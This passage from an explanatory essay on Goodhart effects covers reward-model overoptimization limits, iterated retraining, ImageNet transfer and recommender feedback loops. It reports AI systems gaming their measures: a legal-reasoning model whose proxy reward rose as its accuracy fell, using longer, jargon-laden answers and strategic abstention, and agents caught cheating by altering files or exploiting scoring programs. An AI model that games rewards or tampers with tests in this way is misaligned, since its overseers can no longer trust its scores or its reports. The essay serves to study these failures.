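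More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain from M comparisons within a divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the others. The second term in the minimum then follows from the same √(2 log k) limit that applies to the luckiest of k equally good models, except that here the gain is real.

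When data are the bottleneck, doubling this limit requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew in line with √log M, much more slowly than √M. For their smallest proxy models, log M fitted about equally well. The law describes the height of the peak but not what happens after it, so it complements the curves from Gao and colleagues.

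Developers can also collect fresh judgments during training and update the reward model. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances from each round add up, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that k rounds raise the final score by βd log k over a single round. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. A new test set similarly corrects a benchmark, but the old test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet needed much less correction.

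A strong effect can also be large in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to reason about legal questions. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and the reverse happened on only 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

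Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The paper describes the behaviour as "strategic abstention", so part of the loss may come from questions that the model had learned to avoid. Even so, the target fell almost from the start, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it first improved. We can't tell from one legal model how common this is, but it shows that strong effects can appear without a long period of useful progress first.

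### Whether wider transfer rescues the argument

A defender of the argument could reply that ImageNet gains also carried over to other data better than many people had feared. This is a better argument than the one from new test sets, because ImageNet accuracy differs from general skill at recognizing objects partly through biased labels and unrepresentative pictures, and a larger test set doesn't reduce those problems. If years of optimizing for ImageNet had still improved the general skill, that would be evidence about the extremal and causal kinds of failure as well.

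Model designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on a dozen other datasets of web images. Optimizing ImageNet accuracy, an imperfect proxy, clearly brought large benefits for a long time.

But on the practical datasets, from camera traps to eye scans, gains above about 70% ImageNet accuracy brought little improvement, and the strongest models' recent gains shrank by almost half when measured with corrected labels. These are weak Goodhart effects, or close to it. A few choices that raised the ImageNet score, such as label smoothing, made the network worse for other uses. The third premise, that there was not even a weak effect, therefore holds for population accuracy but not for the targets that would make the argument more general.

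The transfer also happened partly because researchers usually retrained the networks on labelled examples of the new task, which gave them direct feedback about the new target. A proxy is much safer when people can check the target and adjust, and people worry most about cases where nobody can do this.

The findings are good evidence against the claim that optimizing any proxy must eventually ruin the target. They also give us more reason to trust a large random sample, even after heavy use. They provide very little evidence about proxies with systematic errors, such as reward models, and the direct evidence on reward models suggests that optimizing them can eventually ruin the target.

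### Tests that a model can influence

An image classifier can't alter its test, because it only labels the pictures it receives and its answers don't affect the next picture. An AI agent that runs code may be able to change files, find the expected answers or exploit the scoring program, and METR has caught agents cheating in such ways. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects out of their analysis because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

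Deploying a system can also change the data it encounters, even if nobody cheated on the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a fixed test measures performance on data from a distribution T, while the system's real performance depends on D(ω), the distribution that results from deploying system ω. A recommendation algorithm, for instance, can change what its users like. The difference between T and D(ω) isn't sampling error, so a larger test set wouldn't reduce it.

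They illustrate this with a small simulation. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the user's estimated satisfaction, but it underestimates how quickly tastes drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how fast they adjusted their recommendations. Across these versions, the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good.

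The version with the highest proxy score reached only 986 on the target, while the best version reached 56,539. Picking one of 100,000 versions takes less than 17 bits, only slightly more than picking the best of 10,000 image classifiers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but they think it shows why feedback between a system and its users deserves attention.
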